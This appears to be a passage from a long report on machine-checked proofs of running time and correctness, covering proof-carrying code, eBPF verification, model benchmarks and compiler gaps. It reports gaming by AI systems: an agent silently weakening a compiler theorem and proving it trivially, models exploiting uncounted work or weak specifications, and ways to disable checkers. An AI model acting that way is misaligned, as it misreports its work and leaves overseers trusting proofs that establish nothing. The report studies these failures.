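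If cost is defined wrongly, many proofs can pass the checker without establishing anything about running time. *Revisiting average case complexity of multilevel syllogistic* (2026) describes a Lean version of results from 1995. The first definitions in the Lean version did not link running time to a machine. Lean accepted the proofs, but several of the theorems established nothing about complexity until the definitions were repaired.

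### What a loose bound costs

Suppose the company allows one million comparisons per report. Using the exact bound n(n − 1)/2, it can accept lists of up to 1,414 numbers, which take 998,991 comparisons. The simpler bound n² is also true, but with it the company can accept only 1,000 numbers, so it would reject a report with 1,200 numbers that the function could have handled within the budget. The company can't set a limit from the claim "O(n²)", because that claim doesn't give the constant.

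Aspinall and MacKenzie, in *Mobile Resource Guarantees and Policies*, distinguish guaranteed policies from target policies. A guaranteed policy comes with a proof and bounds a resource as a function of input size, like n(n − 1)/2. A target policy sets the device's limit, such as one million steps for lists of up to 1,400 numbers. The consumer then needs to confirm that the function stays below that limit for all permitted inputs. This lets one certificate serve many consumers with different limits.

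Loose bounds often come from a standard rule for nested loops, which multiplies the largest number of inner iterations by the number of outer ones. For the duplicate finder, this gives n(n − 1), twice the true count. *CrossCheck II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) describes a C and C++ compiler plugin with a more precise rule for such loops. On a routine that sorts eight values with the same kind of nesting, the plugin lowered the proved bound from 1,047 cost units to 648.

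Missing information about inputs can raise a bound far more. One benchmark program solves a system of equations with loops that could run up to 99 times, although the program always passes a size of 5. A bound that covered every permitted size came to 22,961,019 units. When the plugin used the sizes the program actually passes, the bound fell to 4,903. A consumer who knows no report has more than 500 numbers should therefore put that limit in the claim and have the code enforce it where the input arrives.

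### Certified limits and automatic bounds

The idea of sending a program with a proof that it stays within a resource limit is more than 25 years old. In *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula and Lee (1998) applied their method to agents in the older sense of programs that travel to another computer and run there. Their policies included limits on resources. A time limit fits easily into their scheme for memory. The idealised processor counts instructions and gets stuck when the count reaches the limit, and the proof must show that this never happens.

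In *Resource Bound Certification*, Crary and Weirich (2000) put the bound on running time into a program's types. Unlike earlier systems for certifying resource bounds, their type system lets a function's permitted time depend on its arguments. Their compiler automatically turns source programs into certified executables, and type-checking is decidable, so the consumer always gets an answer. In the Mobile Resource Guarantees project, the certificate was a proof script for the proof assistant Isabelle. In *Proof-carrying Bytecode*, Gilmore and Prowse packaged the script in the same file as a compiled Java program, and their prototype refused to run a downloaded program that didn't meet the consumer's resource policy.

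All of these schemes need somebody to find the bound. Automatic amortised resource analysis, which Jan Hoffmann and others have developed over two decades, often finds it without any invariants from the programmer. The analysis assigns each data structure a stock of "potential", which must cover every step the program takes. Suppose a list of n numbers carries q·n(n − 1)/2 units, where q is unknown. The duplicate finder takes one number off the list, compares it with the other n − 1, and continues with the shorter list, which must carry q·(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 units. The difference, q(n − 1), must cover n − 1 comparisons at one unit each, so q must be at least 1. For a whole program, a solver for linear inequalities finds the smallest values that satisfy all such conditions together. Here it would return q = 1, which gives the exact bound.

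The method finds only bounds whose shapes the tool tries. But its results are easy to certify. *Formalization of security* (2026) describes a version by Carbonneaux, Hoffmann, Reps and Shao that supports polynomial bounds and produces certificates for Rocq. *Two-Sided Amortized Resource Analysis* (2026) extends the approach to lower bounds, which a consumer could use to judge how loose an upper bound is.

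CrossCheck, Dall'Olio's plugin, also separates finding from checking. A solver searches for invariants and measures, and the certificate records them with multipliers that make each logical step trivial to check. For example, x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 4 imply x + 2y ≤ 11, and a checker that receives the multipliers 1 and 2 only has to multiply and add. Dall'Olio proved in Lean that the checker is sound, so it won't accept a false certificate even if the solver makes an error. The translation from C++ into the certificate's small language remains in the trusted base, although a second, simpler translation cross-checks it for most functions.

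Without any annotations, the plugin bounded 142 of 220 loops in a collection of 29 small real-time programs. It produced accepted certificates for 161 of the 165 functions it bounded. It failed most often on loops with floating-point counters or limits read from memory. In a signal-processing library for embedded chips, it bounded 161 of 786 functions at first, and 616 after Dall'Olio assumed that every integer input lay between 1 and 1,024. On 553 programs from a competition for complexity analysers, it certified bounds for 147, while two established tools that don't produce such certificates bounded 288 and 264.

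### From steps to milliseconds

CrossCheck's cost units are not durations, because the time an instruction takes depends on the processor and on what ran before it. Analysts of worst-case execution time deal with this for car, aircraft and other control software that must respond before a deadline. Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026), in *LLTA*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Limit how often each block of instructions can run. This requires a bound for every loop, since a single unbounded loop makes the total unbounded.
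2. Work out the longest time that each block can take on the chip, which depends on such things as whether its instructions are already in the cache.
3. Find the slowest path that respects the loop bounds. The analysis doesn't try paths one by one. It assigns a variable to each jump for the number of times the program takes it, and a solver maximises the total time.

If each pass through the inner loop of `HasDuplicate` takes at most 10 cycles on a chip running at 160 megahertz, 499,500 passes take at most about 31 milliseconds. That leaves some room within the 50-millisecond deadline for the rest of the function.

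The figure of 10 cycles has to come from a model of the chip's timing. Hölscher and colleagues built such models for LLTA, an analyser that supports two inexpensive families of microcontroller. They measured the instruction times themselves and reverse-engineered the undocumented caches. They don't claim that the models are correct, and they warn that an error in one "propagates silently into every bound". LLTA also does not support chips whose timing depends on how instructions overlap in the processor. An ordinary server has such a processor and runs many programs at once, so for the invoice check a step bound and a timeout are more realistic than a proved deadline.

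Interruptions need their own term in the calculation. Suppose a function needs 1,000 units of time, and an interrupt handler that needs 50 units can run once every 200. While the handler runs, more interrupts may arrive. The response time is the smallest R for which

> 1,000 + 50·⌈R/200⌉ ≤ R,

which is 1,350. CrossCheck can certify bounds of this form, on the assumptions that its cost units match time on the target and that interrupts really are that far apart.

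People often supply loop bounds by hand, and these can also be wrong. Dall'Olio added 84 bounds from the benchmark collection's documentation to loops that the plugin couldn't handle, and compared them with actual runs. Two were one iteration too low, so a total that used either would have relied on a false assumption.

### How Linux limits programs in its kernel

The most widely deployed check on running time is probably the eBPF verifier's limit of a million instructions. The verifier goes through each iteration of each loop and counts the instructions it processes over all paths. If it reaches the end of every path within the limit, no run of the program can execute more instructions than the verifier counted.

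This approach is simple, but it rejects some programs only because they run for too many instructions. At six instructions per comparison, a program that compares every pair in a list of 1,000 numbers would need about three million instructions. The verifier would reject the program, even though a proof with two invariants shows exactly when it stops.

To get around such limits, kernel developers have added helper functions that eBPF programs may call. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that some of these helpers also bypass the verifier's guarantees. One helper, `bpf_loop`, runs a given function up to 2²³ times, about eight million, and programs may nest these loops. Two levels allow about 7 × 10¹³ calls. At one nanosecond each, they would take over 19 hours, which is too long for a kernel extension even though the program does terminate.

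The verifier also rejects short programs when its analysis is too coarse. It mainly tracks the range of values each register can hold and loses many relations between registers. Suppose x is between 0 and 10 and the program computes y = 10 − x. The verifier calculates that y is also between 0 and 10, and therefore that x + y is between 0 and 20. If the program reads position x + y of a 16-byte buffer, the verifier rejects it, although x + y is always 10.

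Hao Sun of ETH Zurich has proposed letting the producer supply the missing fact with a proof. The underlying paper won a best-paper award at SOSP 2025, a leading conference on operating systems, and *bpf*, the cover letter for a set of 17 kernel patches from November 2025, explains the procedure. When the verifier would otherwise reject a program, it retraces the last part of the path more precisely and derives a condition that would let it continue. In the example, this would be:

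> If 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, then x + (10 − x) < 16.

The kernel saves the state of its analysis and sends the condition to an ordinary program outside the kernel, where a solver searches for a proof. The kernel checks the proof in time proportional to its length and then resumes the analysis where it stopped. As in Necula and Lee's original scheme, the kernel computes the statement to be proved and leaves the hard search to the producer, but here it requires a proof only where its own analysis fails, so most programs would need none.

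Sun's proofs can narrow a range of values or show that a path is impossible, which may save the verifier some work. They don't supply loop invariants, so the verifier would probably still have to do the pairwise check one iteration at a time. *VEP* (2025) comes closer to full proof-carrying code for eBPF. Developers annotate their C source, a compiler carries the annotations into the bytecode, and a small checker verifies the annotated bytecode. This lets a developer state an invariant once for all iterations.

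### How well models judge complexity

When a developer asks about speed, a model will usually answer with an order of growth. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) tested how often such answers are right on Python solutions to programming-contest problems. The best of the 14 models tested, a version of DeepSeek-R1, gave the right time complexity 64.2% of the time, while always answering O(n) would have scored 39.5%.

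Writing code to a required complexity was harder. Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra solved 80.0% of the problems when it could use any method, but only 33.5% of its solutions were both correct and in the requested complexity class. Part of the difficulty is artificial, because the benchmark often requires a slower solution than the best one, and models tended to write the fast one anyway. When the fastest available class was requested, the score was 51.8%, which is more relevant to someone who wants fast code.

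A program measures the benchmark's answers by running each solution on inputs of growing size and fitting a curve to the times. On a sample, these answers matched human judgement 84% of the time, so even a perfect model would lose some points. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026. *CWM* (2025) reports that a later Meta model ranked second overall at predicting time complexity on the same benchmark.

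Newer models still have trouble analysing several functions combined. In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) join functions of known complexity into a chain and ask models for the complexity of the whole. They keep only chains whose complexity differs from that of the slowest function. For example, one function might turn a list of n items into a list of all n² pairs, and the next might sort its input in O(m log m) steps for m items. The total is then O(n² log n), which is more than either function's own label suggests. Across this and three other kinds of coding task, every frontier model they tested became less accurate as the tasks combined more parts. Real programs are long chains of this sort, so the bound a model states is best treated as a suggestion for the prover to check.

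### Generated code with proved bounds

There is little work in which a model writes a program and also delivers a machine-checked bound on its running time. Li and colleagues' system proves that existing programs terminate, but it does not bound their running time. CrossCheck can analyse C code regardless of who or what wrote it, but Dall'Olio tested it on existing benchmarks, libraries and randomly generated programs, not on code written by models.

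The clearest example, from a specialised area, is Lehre's *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), which used Claude models to invent search algorithms and prove in Lean how long they take on average. The algorithms search for the best string of n bits by asking an oracle to score one string after another, and each question counts as one step. A series of Lean checks excluded useless designs, such as an algorithm that ignores the scores. Of 15 runs with frontier models, 12 ended with a proved bound. In one run, the model designed an algorithm that solves a new problem with on the order of n² questions, while a classical method needs exponentially many.

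The bounds were often loose. In one test problem, the score is the number of correct bits before the first mistake, counting in a hidden order. For n = 1,000 bits, the model's first proven bound for its algorithm comes to about 4 billion questions. After Lehre supplied one extra inequality, the model proved a bound of about 11 million for essentially the same algorithm, whose true average is around 680,000. The bounds apply to the average number of questions, so a single run may exceed them without contradicting the proof.

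Lehre counted only the questions an algorithm asked about its input, and two of the 12 successful runs exploited this. The task was to find the smallest set of points that touches every connection in a network, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. The model's algorithm asked enough questions to learn the whole network, then computed the answer without asking any more. Lean accepted a bound of order n³ for one version of the problem because that computation was not counted. Lehre describes this as a well-known weakness of counting only questions. A company that counted only comparisons in its invoice checker would have the same problem, and pressure to prove a low bound could lead a model to exploit it.

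## Getting a model to produce the code and its proof

The systems that wrote a file function in Dafny and found termination measures for C programs both relied on the same loop, in which a checker's error messages go back to the model for another attempt. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, describe a standard version:

1. A script puts the specification into a file with marked gaps for the code, the proof and any helper functions, and sends the file to the model.
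2. The model returns text for each gap, and the script inserts it.
3. A validation step searches the inserted text for known ways of switching the checker off.
4. The checker runs on the complete file.
5. If the file passes both steps, the loop ends. Otherwise the model receives its last file with the error messages and tries again, up to a limit.

Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts at most tasks, and other experiments have allowed as many as 64.

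The validation step is necessary because verification languages let programmers leave work unfinished. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In Dafny, `assume false` makes everything after it provable, since anything follows from a false statement. The gaps are there to stop the model from editing the specification, but Bursuc and colleagues realized that a model could comment out the specification between two gaps by opening a comment in the first and closing it in the second. None of their models did this.

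The error messages make a large difference. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (*VeriContest*, 2026) collected 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, with specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. On 200 of these problems, they gave models the specification and correct code and asked only for the proof. GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% within ten independent attempts, but 48.5% within ten rounds of using the error messages to repair its proof. GLM-4.7-Flash, a much weaker model, stayed at 2.5% regardless of the number of repair rounds.

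Models also need context from the project in the prompt. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) found that models proved significantly more theorems from two Rocq projects when given the definitions and lemmas used in the original proof, or the earlier part of the same file.

### What the model learns from a failed check

Automated verifiers such as Dafny and Verus need annotations and search for the proof themselves. Here is an example adapted from Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, a function that finds the largest item in an array:

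```dafny
method Max(items: array<int>) returns (top: int)
  requires 0 < items.Length
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < items.Length ==> top >= items[j]
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < items.Length && top == items[j]
{
  top := items[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < items.Length
  {
    if items[i] > top { top := items[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The code is correct, but Dafny reports that it can't prove the postconditions. After a loop, Dafny knows little more about the variables that the loop changes than that the loop condition is now false and the invariants hold, and this loop has no invariants. The model can repair the function by adding three lines after the `while` line:

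```dafny
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
```

When the loop ends, i equals the length of the array, so the second invariant covers every item. The executable code hasn't changed, and the solver works out the individual steps of the proof.

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the model writes those steps as a script of commands called tactics, for example "use induction on this list". After each tactic, the assistant can display what is known and what remains to be proved. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P3*, discuss the same problem for lists in Lean. A short solution is a fold, which goes through the list and keeps a running maximum, starting from the first item. Suppose the list begins with x and y and continues with ys. A straightforward induction gets stuck here:

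We know that folding over ys from x gives a number at least as large as x and every item of ys. We need to prove that folding over ys from max(x, y) gives a number at least as large as x, y and every item of ys.

For the list 3, 7, 5, the known fact is about a fold that starts from 3, but the proof needs a fact about a fold that starts from 7. The model repairs the proof by proving a lemma for every starting value and applying it to max(x, y). The displayed goal shows the mismatch, whereas an automated verifier that times out may not show why the proof failed.

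This difference seems to matter more as programs grow. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had 30 minutes to write and verify an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor design. It finished with Rocq, producing 1,859 lines, but it never got all of its 2,070 lines of Dafny verified because it kept trying new conditions and running into solver timeouts. Each tool was tried only once, so this is weak evidence that Rocq is better in general.

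The model could also avoid the extra lemma by choosing different code. If the function returns the larger of the first item and the maximum of the rest, an ordinary induction works. Li and colleagues' system, P3, has the model sketch the program and the proof together and compare several plans before writing either. In tests with four models on three benchmarks, P3 always solved more tasks than the better of two simpler methods, by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points.

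One task was to delete an item from a red-black tree, a kind of balanced search tree. An agent that wrote the code first and tried to delete the item in place reached 6,344 lines without completing a proof. P3 rebuilt the tree instead and finished in 1,105 lines. A code-first attempt that also rebuilt the tree needed 1,176 lines, so most of the benefit came from the decision to rebuild. But rebuilding a large tree takes much longer than deleting one item in place. Code that is easy to prove correct can be slow, so a consumer who cares about speed should put a step bound in the claim.

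### Results with a ready-made specification

Most experiments test whether a model can satisfy a specification it is given. In 2023, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4 the annotations for 60 textbook-style Dafny functions. With three tries and feedback from Dafny, GPT-4 wrote correct code for up to 53 of them.

The benchmarks of 2025 were harder. *VERINA* (2025) contains 189 hand-checked programming tasks in Lean. *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (2026) reports that specialised provers did best in the original evaluation, solving about 11% of the proof tasks with up to 64 revisions per proof. The best general model, o4-mini, solved 3.6%. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly matched the specialised provers with only 16 revisions.

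In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages. Each model had to write both the code and the proof.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The paper's headline figures come from the last column, so they overstate what a user of one model could have expected. Dafny probably did best because its solver fills in most of the proof for short programs. Verus must also handle machine-level details such as overflow. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics. Their agents also received Lean's feedback only five times per task. Some successes meant little, since in a sample of accepted answers roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and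 another 15% were poor translations.

The task is easier when the code already exists and only the annotations are missing. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 such programs, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1.

By 2026, agents with more time and better tools were solving most of the tasks in Verina. P3 wrote accepted code and proofs for 72% to 77% of Verina's tasks, depending on the model, and for 39% to 48% of AlgoVeri, a set of 77 classical algorithms. Each attempt could cost up to $30 and take up to three hours.

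Li and colleagues also built Lean4Commit0, whose tasks come from 108 real software libraries. Many of its specifications relate several functions to each other. For example, Fabric, a Python tool for running commands on remote machines, stores settings at different levels of priority. If a program sets a key at a low level and then at a higher one, a lookup must return the higher-priority value. A proof of this must cover both the "set" and "get" functions. P3 solved 16% to 22% of the libraries. The best model in that test was Claude Opus 4.7, so these scores may already be well out of date.

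Progress on VeriContest has been fast. In the original evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored highest at writing a proof in a single attempt, with 13.8%. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every problem in the benchmark. They work at Asymptotic, which makes the verifier, Rust-Prover. It translates the Rust code and the specification into Lean, and turns the 1,007 problems of an earlier version of the benchmark into 1,325 theorems.

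One problem asks for a function that reverses the digits of a whole number. The loop keeps the digits still to be processed in `cur` and the reversed digits in `res`. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Opus 5.5 used the invariant that both numbers are non-negative and that continuing the specification's reversal from the current pair gives the expected answer. It wrote the roughly 150-line proof in about two minutes, using three official checks.

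The full run took about 35 hours with three agents in parallel and cost $1,792. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and none needed more than seven checks. But the agents could test drafts in Lean as often as they liked between official checks, so these weren't single attempts as the original benchmark defines them. Every proof had to leave the theorem unchanged, and Lean had to confirm that it used no axioms beyond the three standard ones, which rules out `sorry` even inside a lemma.

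Serbanuta and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 with Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, to separate the effect of the new tool from that of the new model. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts, so the improvement doesn't depend on Lean. The Verus proofs had been public since May, so some of them may have been in Opus 5.5's training data, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

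The Lean version has a different weakness, which is that each proof is about a translation of the Rust program, so the translator must be trusted. Serbanuta and colleagues ran the translated programs for 105 problems on 19,555 test cases and found no disagreement with the Rust originals. For 27 problems, they first had to rewrite part of the code or specification so that the tools could handle it.

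Cheaper models can do much of this work. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort or higher, and at medium effort each theorem cost about 50 cents. In a second run of the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, and Opus 5.5 then tried the ones Luna had failed to prove. Luna proved 1,146 theorems and Opus proved the other 179, at a total recorded cost of 643 dollars.

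These benchmarks mostly require functional correctness, which usually takes more proof than a claim that a program stays in one folder. In late 2026, a consumer can reasonably expect a model to supply the proof for a short, self-contained function with a good specification.

### Results when the model writes the specification too

When a model starts from a description in ordinary language, a proof shows only that the code matches the model's interpretation of the task. In 2023, GPT-4 produced correct code and annotations for 24 of the 60 functions on its first try. With 20 tries per function, it produced at least one correct answer for 41 of them, but the correct answer must then be identified among the 20.

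Sun and colleagues built Clover for this purpose. It compares the code, the annotations and the description. Dafny first checks the code against the annotations. GPT-4 then recreates one item from another in five ways, such as writing new code from the annotations alone, and Clover compares each result with the original. For example, the postcondition of `Pick` doesn't specify what to return when `i` is too large. Code written from the annotations alone might return 0 in that case. If the original returns the last item, the two versions disagree, which suggests that the annotations are incomplete.

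Clover picked out a correct answer for 39 of the 41 functions. In a separate test, it accepted 87% of correct examples and rejected all 240 examples with deliberate errors, which Dafny alone would have accepted. These results are encouraging, but the programs were small, and Clover compared two pieces of code on only five inputs. GPT-4 also often overlooked missing or additional information when comparing descriptions. Clover is therefore a good filter, but it does not guarantee that the annotations match the description.

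*CLEVER* (2025) uses a stricter test. For each of 161 problems, the model writes a specification in Lean and must prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. Its code must then satisfy the hidden specification, so the model can't pass by writing a vacuous one. *CLEVER* also avoids reference specifications that contain the algorithm. If a specification requires the result to equal `sort(xs)` and defines `sort` as a program, a model can copy that program and prove the theorem without solving the problem.

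Models have been worse at writing specifications than at writing code. Papernotes' *VERINA*, a summary of the benchmark's 2026 conference version, reports that the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72.6% on code and 52.3% on specifications. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%. It scored 6.8% when a single answer had to contain a correct specification, code and proof. *VeriBench* (2026), which also requires the model to state the theorems, found that stating them was at least as severe a bottleneck as proving them.

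The complete score on VeriContest's proofs in October 2026 relied on specifications that came with the benchmark. For customers' code, somebody has to write the specification from scratch, and Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well their results will carry over.

### A compiler proof in four days

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) shows how the loop works on a larger project. It describes a compiler proof that a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, wrote in four days in February 2026. The finished proof has 7,783 lines of Rocq, although the report's introduction and conclusion still put it at about 6,000.

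The proof concerns one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq's own language. This stage names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes roughly "let r be g(x), then compute f(r)". The theorem is that if the original program finishes with some value, the transformed program finishes with a corresponding value.

Paraskevopoulou gave the agent a lot of help, most importantly a finished 5,294-line proof for a closely related transformation, which she and a colleague had developed over several months. She told the agent to adapt the proof's technique, chose the order of the work, reviewed the results and sometimes explained a step in ordinary language. She also noticed that the agent's first version of the main theorem was too narrow to use inside larger programs. Near the end, when the agent got stuck on one of the easier files, she changed two tactics by hand.

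The agent wrote everything else. It stated the theorems and laid out the thirteen cases of the main one, leaving gaps that it filled later. It invented helper lemmas, ran Rocq, read the errors and tried again, sometimes for hours without supervision. It could only compile whole files, not view the proof state after each tactic, so small repairs were slow and sometimes repeated without progress. An earlier attempt to have it complete an abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines had stalled.

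Paraskevopoulou supervised the work while doing other things and didn't record her own hours. The comparison with several months is also uneven, because the earlier project had to invent the technique that the agent reused. The experiment shows that a model can adapt a known proof to a difficult new case, but not that it could have found the method alone.

The worst problem came from a claim about programs that run forever. The older proof had handled these by showing that the transformed program takes at least as many steps as the original. The new transformation can reduce the number of steps, in one example from three to two. The agent removed the step-count requirement from the statement without reporting the obstacle, then satisfied what remained by supplying zero. Rocq accepted the weaker statement, and the change came to light only during work on the top-level theorem. The agent later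 produced a correct counterexample to the original approach, and the published theorem covers only programs that finish.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that models later extended the proof to programs that run forever and to a richer source language, though "not without frustration". GPT-5.4 was much more effective at this work than the model in the first experiment.

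### Training against a checker

A checker can also help train the model. The model makes many attempts at each task, and the checker scores each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that passed. Nobody has to grade the attempts by hand. The tasks must be neither too hard nor too easy, however. If every attempt at a task fails, all the scores are 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

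This reward is hard to earn with an invalid proof. A model rewarded for passing tests can memorise the expected outputs, and one rewarded by human graders can learn to sound convincing, but neither tactic makes a sound checker accept an invalid proof. The training system must still reject constructs that skip a proof, such as `sorry` and `assume`. Verus has a `--no-cheating` option for this, which Xie and colleagues used throughout.

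The specification is much easier to exploit. If the model can write its own, the postcondition `ensures true` earns full reward for any code that terminates without errors, and training will teach the model to write specifications like it. A fixed specification prevents this but can still reward the wrong code. The version of `Pick` that returns 0 when i is too large would earn the same reward as the version the developer wanted. Bursuc and colleagues saw models exploit weak specifications in this way, with trivial solutions that technically satisfied the task.

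Training data therefore needs a filter for weak specifications, and the methods that benchmark designers use would work for this too. Li and colleagues check for three faults in Lean4Commit0:

- **Impossible specifications:** they run the original library on test inputs and confirm that its outputs satisfy the specification.
- **Loose specifications:** they introduce small errors into the library and confirm that the specification rejects the changed outputs.
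- **Vacuous specifications:** a model looks for statements that are trivially true or don't depend on the functions in the task.

For `Pick`, the second check could change the code so that it returns 0 when i is too large. The changed code would still satisfy the postcondition, which would expose the missing requirement. In Lean4Commit0, the final specifications reject 98.6% of such changes on average.

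Xie and colleagues used a similar method on VeriContest, which they offer as both training data and a test, and found 60 incomplete postconditions. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original postcondition accepted the answer −9 and −8. These filters catch only the kinds of errors that a person or program deliberately introduces, so a model trained hard to earn points may still find a wrong answer that a postcondition accepts.

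Earlier work applied the same kind of training to single answers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum, introduced "Self-Proving models", which learn to prove to a fixed verification program that each answer is right. The paper's main example is the greatest common divisor. To show that 6 is the answer for 12 and 18, a model can supply the equation 6 = 18 − 12. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any other common divisor must also divide 18 − 12, so none can be larger than 6.

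The model can learn from examples of accepted proofs, from the verifier's results, or from both. The user can check each answer, whereas a test score only measures how often the model is right on average. People fix the verification program in advance, so the model cannot weaken the claim. But they need such a program for every kind of question, and each proof covers only one answer rather than all runs of a program.

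Reinforcement learning has helped produce specialised provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one of the two that led the original Verina evaluation. Specialised systems still had an advantage in early 2026. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the specialised Goedel-Code-Prover completed 54.0% of CLEVER's correctness proofs when given working code, while general reasoning models completed at most 23.6%. By October, general models were proving all of VeriContest, so a company that needs proofs for ordinary functions may not need a specialised model.

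## Proving the claim about the compiled program

Dafny, Verus and most Lean projects check claims about source code, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. A proof about the source covers the running program only if every step in between preserves the claim. For `Pick`, those steps include the Dafny compiler, which produces C#, Java or another language, and that language's compiler and runtime.

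### What a compiler can break

*Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines how compiler bugs affect zkVMs, systems that run a compiled program and produce a cryptographic proof that they ran it correctly. If the compiler mistranslates the source, the proof is still valid, but only for the mistranslated program. The study started from known bugs in LLVM, the compiler framework behind Rust. An AI agent had up to four hours per bug to find a Rust program that triggers it, and the study kept only the bugs where running that program confirmed the wrong result.

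A correct compiler can also invalidate a claim, because it only has to preserve behavior that the language standard defines. Suppose a C function overwrites an array with zeros before it returns, so that a password doesn't stay in memory. Nothing reads the array afterwards, so the compiler may delete the overwriting. A source-level proof that the array ends up full of zeros would still be valid, but the password would remain in memory. The compiler may also delete the test `if (i + 1 < i)`, which is meant to detect overflow in a signed integer. The C standard leaves such overflow undefined, so the compiler may assume it never happens. A verifier that assumes that signed integers wrap around would have proved that the test works.

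Some failures come from running out of resources that don't appear in the source code, such as stack space. Consider a parser for nested lists that calls itself at every opening bracket, using 100 bytes of stack each time. With the usual Linux stack of 8 megabytes, it crashes after about 84,000 levels, so an attacker can crash it with a one-megabyte file of opening brackets. Most source-level verifiers would accept this parser because they assume that the stack never runs out. To prove that the machine code never crashes, somebody has to bound the depth, for example by having the parser reject anything nested more than 1,000 levels deep, which limits its stack use to about 100,000 bytes.

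The runtime system can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes feeding random inputs to a verified Lean version of the compression library zlib. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime that every compiled Lean program depends on.

### Ways to close the gap

One solution is a compiler with its own proof. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source does, provided the source has no undefined behaviour. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. But they cover every program it compiles, so a developer who has proved something about C code doesn't need a separate proof for the assembly code. The standard theorem still assumes an unlimited stack, so the parser could overflow the stack and crash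 even if CompCert had compiled it correctly.

Many source-level proofs have another gap before compilation, because they are about a translation of the source into the prover's language. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, want a mechanical translation based on a formal definition of the source language, ideally by a verified or independently validated translator. If a model writes its own Lean version, the proof is only about the model's interpretation of the code. They cite a case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database, implements the Raft protocol. Claude returned essentially the description from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. As a low-effort safeguard, Tolmach and Klaus suggest compiling the formal version and comparing its outputs with the original program's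 on the same generated inputs.

The remaining option is to prove the claim about the machine code directly, as Necula and Lee did, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

Proving the claim about the compiled program requires far more detail than proving it about the source. For the line `x := a[k]` in `Pick`, Dafny only needs 0 ≤ k < n. If each item takes eight bytes and the array starts at address p, the machine code reads from p + 8k. The prover has to show that this sum doesn't wrap around at 2⁶⁴, that the register meant to hold p still holds it, and that no earlier write through another pointer has changed the stored length. It must even show that the function returns to its caller, since the return address is stored in memory, where a stray write could replace it.

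### A small operating system, down to the instructions

Language models have made this amount of detail manageable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. Their theorem is about the exact file that the build produces, running on a model of an eight-core RISC-V computer that includes interrupts, a disk and power failures.

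The theorem implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. This is a safety property, so a computer that printed nothing would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore suggest running the system in an emulator to confirm that it responds. They haven't proved that every process keeps making progress, or that one process can't learn another's data. The theorem also doesn't cover the output once a user has overwritten the shell program, although the kernel is still protected.

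The project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework, and exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, which nobody had to read because Rocq checks that they establish the final theorem. But the two researchers laid out the overall plan and were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications, and their prompts were about three times as long as the paper. The microkernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and Tolmach and Klaus say its specification alone took years of expert work. The two theorems differ too much to compare the effort directly, but 102 days is a large change for a kernel that nobody had designed for verification.

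### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

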